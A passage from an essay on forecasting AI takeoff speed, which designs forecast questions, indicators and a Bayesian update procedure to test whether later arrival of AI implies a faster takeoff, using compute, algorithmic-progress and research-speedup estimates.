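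Separate questions with limits of one, three and ten years would provide more information, though the ten-year question needs a much later deadline. Metaculus mostly avoids censoring by keeping casens's question open until 2150 and scheduling its resolution for 2200, but few of today's forecasters will live to see their scores.

### Benchmarks that stop measuring

A fixed time limit doesn't help if the measurement stops before takeoff ends. METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete is one of the best available, but longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project in December 2025, worried that METR would basically have given up on measuring them by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether AI's abilities were growing steadily or shooting upward.

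Similarly, once AI gets nearly everything right on a benchmark with a maximum score, its score can hardly rise, however fast it is improving. If the end of takeoff depends on such a benchmark, the threshold needs to be well below the maximum, and the rules should name a replacement in case the organization that runs it stops publishing results.

Kokotajlo would rather have regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. By August 2026, this was also Lifland and colleagues' favorite method for predicting the Automated Coder. The studies don't require ever-longer test tasks, but they depend on AI companies' cooperation because the programmers who matter most work there.

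### Milestones that people recognize late

People can also disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone even when they have all the evidence they need. In January 2026, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence described a dispute over whether Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its editor, Cotra, rejected the claim that it did and called for clearer milestones.

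More specific milestones help, but somebody still has to test whether they have been met. Cotra later reviewed some forecasts for 2026, in which one milestone required AI to make a video game from a single paragraph of instructions. Planned Obsolescence reports that two AI models judged this had "probably" happened early, because people were selling games advertised as made almost entirely with AI. Cotra suspected that most of those games had involved more human help, but thought a good setup could probably meet the requirement, so the milestone may have been reached without anyone demonstrating it.

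The same may be true of weak AGI. In October 2026, Metaculus still listed its arrival as an open question, but forecasters gave about a 25% chance to dates before September 23 of that year. Taken literally, they thought there was a one-in-four chance that it had already arrived without the site recognizing it. (Some of this may come from old forecasts that people never updated.)

For a conditional question, organizers can set the start date retrospectively, when better evidence is available. They should choose the date AI first had the ability, not the date everyone agreed that it did, because late agreement could cut years off the measured takeoff. They should also try to set the start date before they know how long takeoff lasted, since a panel that has just seen superintelligence arrive may find signs of it in much earlier systems.

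### Capabilities that companies keep secret

An AI company might use its best model for research long before it releases it, or never release it. Suppose a company builds an AC in January 2028, outsiders find out that October, and superintelligence arrives in January 2030 and is obvious to everyone. The takeoff lasts 24 months, but outsiders who count from when they found out would measure 15.

If companies become more secretive over time, that will also make later takeoffs look faster. A 24-month takeoff that starts in 2035 will look like it took six months if the company hides its AC for 18 months. If companies hide superintelligence instead, takeoffs will look longer than they are.

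Access to a company's internal evidence helps date the start of takeoff, but the date may still be imprecise. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in the fall of 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If takeoff is defined as starting when progress reaches twice its historical rate, it had just begun according to METR's best estimate, but given the range, it could have begun months earlier or not at all. A question with a one-year limit could resolve either way depending on which start date the resolver chose. An error of a few months would matter much less with a limit of five or ten years.

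## A set of forecast questions for the claim about later AI

Forecasters could start testing the claim "later AI implies faster takeoff" now. They would need one question about takeoff itself, several indicators that resolve much sooner, and a comparison of how fast AI has mastered different skills. The question wording, thresholds and start periods here are invented examples. The current values are published estimates, except for a few rough calculations, which are labeled.

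### The takeoff question

The Automated Coder is a practical start milestone because modellers already forecast its date. Superintelligence is a poor end milestone because there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The AI Futures Project also uses a lower milestone, AI that matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Evaluators can test for this directly by comparing the AI with experts on the same tasks. But takeoff would then count as slow if AI took a long time to reach expert level, even if it reached superintelligence soon after.

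Three evaluators with access to company records could determine when both milestones were reached. To test for expert-level AI, they might draw 100 tasks from 20 fields, have leading experts and the AI do each one, and require the AI to match or beat the experts on at least 95.

Forecasters then consider three periods in which the first Automated Coder could arrive: before 2030, 2030 to 2034, and 2035 to 2044. For each period, they estimate the probability that expert-level AI follows within 12 months, and within 36 months, if the first Automated Coder arrives then. The time limits are the same for every takeoff, so censoring can't make later ones look faster. The last question would resolve by the end of 2047.

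Someone who accepts the claim should give higher probabilities for the later periods, but the forecasts for those periods will probably be void. In mid-2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. That leaves a 20% chance that it arrives in the middle period and at most a 20% chance that it arrives in the last.

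Halstead's numbers assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the questions need a rule for pauses. It is safer to void forecasts only if a pause of more than six months begins before the start milestone, and to keep counting time through any later pause. A frighteningly fast takeoff might prompt a pause, and voiding forecasts when that happens would remove fast takeoffs from the record. A second copy of the questions could cover cases where a pause delayed the start.

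### Joint forecasts from rival models

Each modeller should also submit a joint forecast, with a probability for every combination of start period and takeoff length. The table shows three invented forecasts. The three numbers in each cell are the percentages for a takeoff of up to 12 months, 12 to 36 months, and more than 36 months.

| Automated Coder arrives | "Hardware piles up" | "Hard throughout" | "No link" |
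|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 9 / 15 / 36 | 24 / 18 / 18 | 18 / 15 / 27 |
| 2030–2034 | 6 / 6 / 8 | 5 / 5 / 10 | 6 / 5 / 9 |
| 2035–2044 | 11 / 5 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 14 | 6 / 5 / 9 |

All three models use Halstead's dates (with the last 20% placed before 2045), so they differ only on takeoff. If AI arrives in the last period, the probability that takeoff lasts 36 months or less is (11 + 5) / 20 = 80% under the hardware model and 30% under the "hard throughout" model.

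The AI Futures Project could fill in such a table by counting its simulated runs. Halstead has already forecast the takeoff from Automated Coder to expert-level AI, and his adjustments to the model show why the joint forecast needs to be made after all adjustments. He reweighted the runs to match his own dates for the Automated Coder, which changes how likely each date is but not how long takeoff lasts given the date. To allow for AI that automates chip production, he also gave each run a maximum takeoff length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. The longest takeoffs in this model tend to come late, so the limits probably shrink the difference in takeoff length between early and late AI.

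The cells would have different values under a rival model. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments and not on the amount of research labor. They derive from this that the growth rate of METR's time horizon, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they estimate that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the simple trend continued.

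In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, the speed of progress depends on how fast the stock of chips grows, not on its size. Suppose takeoff requires a fixed number of doublings of the time horizon, and computing power grows as in the simpler model from METR, where growth slows after 2030. By a rough calculation, a takeoff that would last three years if it started in 2030 would last almost four if it started in 2040. This contradicts the hardware argument, but partly because Whitfill and colleagues assume that software alone can't drive a takeoff. Their evidence is also limited. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in two families of models, and they don't consider that decisive.

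Modellers should archive their code along with their numbers, because models change. Evaluators will set the start date afterwards. Organizers should score the last forecast each modeller submitted before that date, because a forecast made between the start and its announcement might already draw on rumors about how fast takeoff is going.

### How many copies could existing chips run?

If the hardware argument is right, the longer AI takes to arrive, the more copies of it developers can run on the first day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated this number for the AI of 2025. OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which suggests 80 million digital workers. But on METR's coding tasks, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens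 to do a day's human work, which suggests 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

That calculation assumed OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later put OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, about half of them for running models. Scaling up in proportion gives about 13 million digital workers. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computing in 2026, so the number could now be around 40 million. Both estimates are rough and assume that new models need no more computing power per unit of work than GPT-5 did.

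That assumption deserves its own forecast question. If every new model uses up the extra computing power, the number of copies will stay flat and no overhang will build up. *Counting AGIs*, which collects several such estimates, quotes Tom Davidson as expecting the number to grow, from 3 million copies of GPT-5 to 30 million of GPT-6.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, so a developer that wanted millions of AI researchers would have to take them away from paying customers. Even having that many researchers may not be enough. Phil Trammell argues in a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page that progress could be limited by how well researchers, human or AI, can divide up work and recombine the results.

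### How fast are computing stocks growing?

Chip companies had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The five leading developers it tracks were using about 6.1 million, or 30%, and OpenAI alone about 9%. A single developer could therefore expand a lot by taking a larger share.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. The number of copies may be growing faster than computing power. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips are better suited to running agents.

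Short-term forecasts of this indicator can be quite accurate. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year from 10 million H100-equivalents. That implies roughly 20 million at the end of the year, which is close to the actual figure. Future answers could come from the chip sales database on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, last updated on November 24, 2026.

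### Do software gains come faster and faster?

Better software lets developers build equally capable AI with less computing power. If each tenfold reduction takes less time than the one before, AI could take off quickly without any new chips.

Nobody knows the current rate of algorithmic progress well enough to say whether it is rising. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year and attributed about threefold a year of that to better algorithms. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60×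 per Year* estimates roughly 16- to 60-fold a year.

Within Ho's interval, a tenfold saving could take from 7 to 40 months. Someone who used one method in 2027 and another in 2030 could easily report an acceleration that never happened, so the question has to specify the method in advance.

It should also fix the size of the training runs. Ho describes an experiment in which a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the size weren't fixed, a developer that only built bigger models would appear to be improving its software.

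Estimates of how much additional research improves software fall on both sides of the level at which progress would accelerate by itself. But according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Three of the four measures in a report on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page also show strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A single new method can cause a one-time jump in the rate of progress, so this is weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

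If they do, there may be plenty of room for them. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient after AI automates AI research.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Estimates of the speedup in coding differ widely. In trials by METR, AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, the average answer was a fourfold speedup. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate in the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update is in between, at twofold.

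Kokotajlo thinks the extra speed, meaning the speedup minus one, doubles about every five months. He expects an Automated Coder at about a 20-fold speedup, which is an extra speed of 19. Extra speed takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which points to the spring of 2028. On the same trend, the total speedup would take about 11 months to go from 3-fold to 10-fold. A much shorter time would suggest an abrupt takeoff.

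The speedup of research labor as a whole is probably smaller, because coding is only part of the work. The METR model was based on the assumption that it was between 1.33 and 2 in January 2026. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated it at 1.7, and Kokotajlo took that estimate into account. Outsiders can see some signs of the speedup in public code. According to Epoch AI, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex completed very demanding work rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026.

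### A test across many skills

Separate skills can partly substitute for repeated takeoffs. For each skill, researchers would record when AI matched an average practitioner and when it passed the best one. If the claim holds for skills, the time between those two dates should be shorter for skills in which AI matched the average practitioner later.

The AI Futures Project has already used data of this kind, looking at how quickly AI moved through the human range on various measures to estimate how fast research taste will improve. That estimate requires only a typical speed, but testing the claim about later AI requires comparing early entries with late ones. Research taste itself would be an unfinished case, because Lifland estimates that the best researchers get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and AI has so far only matched experts in preliminary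 tests.

An invented example shows how the comparison works. Each date is the start of the year, and the last column shows how much a general index of AI capabilities rose between the dates. The index rises by 8 points a year until 2024 and by 15 a year after that, which is close to how Epoch AI's index has risen.

| Skill | AI enters the human range | AI passes the best humans | Years | Index points |
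|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2016 | 2020 | 4 | 32 |
| 2 | 2018 | 2023 | 5 | 40 |
| 3 | 2021 | 2024 | 3 | 24 |
| 4 | 2022 | 2025 | 3 | 31 |
| 5 | 2023 | 2026 | 3 | 38 |
| 6 | 2024 | 2026 | 2 | 30 |
| 7 | 2024 | Not by 2027 | More than 3 | More than 45 |

Among the skills that AI has passed, the first three it entered took four years on average and the next three took 2.7. The later skills took less time because AI was improving faster at everything by then. Measured in index points, the averages are 32 and 33, so the later skills weren't any easier to master. This matters for takeoff because the general pace could also drop. If growth in computing power slows in the 2030s, skills that AI enters then may take longer.

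The correction isn't perfect, since an index built from benchmarks already includes many of the skills in the test. Progress in different skills is also linked, so many skills may count as only a few independent cases. A headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reads "Benchmark scores are well correlated, even across domains".

Leaving out skill 7 also biases the result, because it is a late skill that AI is taking a long time to pass. A fixed window solves this. Within three years, AI passed one of the three early skills and three of the four late ones. Within 36 index points, it passed two of the three early skills and two of the four late ones. After both corrections, the late skills look slightly slower, though seven cases are far too few to tell.

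The choice of skills can bias the test in either direction. Researchers tend to remember famous contests, such as chess, and may never have measured skills that AI mastered quickly. Today the bias runs the other way, because the skills AI has yet to master are unusually long or hard to grade, and AI may take longer to master them for that reason alone. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that nobody can now build a short, text-only, easily graded reasoning benchmark on which human experts still beat AI. To limit bias, researchers could draw skills at random from an existing list of work tasks and publish the selection before they look up any dates.

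### The full set of questions

In this table, "faster" is the view that later AI brings a faster takeoff, and "slower" is the opposite view.

| Question | Source of the answer | Resolves | Which view the answer favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the first Automated Coder arrives in this start period, will expert-level AI follow within 12 months? Within 36 months? | Three evaluators with access to company records | 12 and 36 months after the start, by the end of 2047 at the latest | Before 2030, yes favors "slower" and no favors "faster". From 2035, the reverse. |
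| What probability does each model give to every combination of start period and takeoff length? | Dated files with each model's code | Submitted every January, scored when takeoff resolves | The view behind the model with the best score for takeoff length |
| Can OpenAI's chips run at least twice as many human-equivalent copies of its newest model as a year ago? | A repeat of the token calculation by Epoch AI | Every December, 2027–2034 | Yes favors "faster", no favors "slower" |
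| Did the computing power of AI chips sold this year at least double from last year? | Chip sales database from Epoch AI | Every March, 2028–2035 | Yes favors "faster", no favors "slower" |
| At a fixed training scale, did a tenfold software saving take less time than the one before? | Yearly tests with one published method | End of 2029 and end of 2034 | Yes by 2029 favors "slower". A first yes by 2034 favors "faster". |
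| Did AI's speedup of coding go from 3-fold to 10-fold in under six months? | Repeated trials inside AI companies | End of 2029 and end of 2034 | Yes by 2029 favors "slower". A first yes by 2034 favors "faster". |
| Did the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rise by less than 10 points in any two years while the world's stock of AI chips at least doubled? | Capabilities index and chip sales database | End of 2034, or when the Automated Coder arrives | Yes favors "faster", no favors "slower" |
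| After correcting for general progress, did AI pass the best humans sooner in skills it entered later? | Human and AI scores for a list of skills fixed in 2027 | End of 2034 | Yes favors "faster", no favors "slower" or no link |

Answers to the questions about software savings and coding speed are direct evidence only about takeoff speed. How they bear on the claim depends on when the gains come. Rapid gains before 2030 would suggest that AI is easy to build and will arrive early and take off fast. Gains that speed up only after a long wait would fit the hardware argument better.

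The question about a two-year stall tests whether researchers lack an idea they need for further progress. There is no sign of a stall now, since the AI Futures Project estimates that the index is growing by about 15 points a year.

### How an undecided forecaster would update

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three invented models a probability of one-third. After new evidence, the forecaster multiplies each model's probability by the likelihood of that evidence under the model, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table follows one possible future in which AI comes late. The likelihoods are invented, and each takes the earlier rows into account. The last three columns list the models in the order "hardware piles up", "hard throughout" and "no link".

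| Evidence | Likelihood (%) | Ratio | Probability afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Automated Coder by the end of 2034 | 20, 20, 20 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 33, 33, 33 |
| Capabilities stalled for two years while the stock of chips doubled | 45, 15, 30 | 3 : 1 : 2 | 50, 17, 33 |
| One developer can run a billion copies of the first Automated Coder | 90, 60, 75 | 6 : 4 : 5 | 56, 13, 31 |
| Expert-level AI follows within 36 months | 80, 30, 55 | 16 : 6 : 11 | 68, 6, 26 |

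The late date doesn't change the probabilities of the three models, because it was equally likely under each. The billion copies change them only a little, because after years of growing chip stocks, a large number of copies was likely under every model. A forecaster who forgot this and gave the copies the same 3 : 1 : 2 ratio as the stall would count much of the same evidence twice and put the hardware model at 64% instead of 56%.

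The last row matters more. If expert-level AI takes longer than 36 months, the ratio is 4 : 14 : 9, the probability of the hardware model falls from 56% to 33%, and "no link" becomes the most likely model, at 41%.

But on Halstead's numbers, AI is more likely to arrive before 2030, in which case there may be no stall to learn from. If it does arrive by then, and each hypothesis again starts at one-third, a takeoff of up to 36 months would lower the hardware model to 24% and raise "hard throughout" to 42%. A longer takeoff would raise the hardware model to 44% and lower "hard throughout" to 22%. "No link" stays at 33% in both cases, because its prediction for early AI is exactly halfway between the other two.
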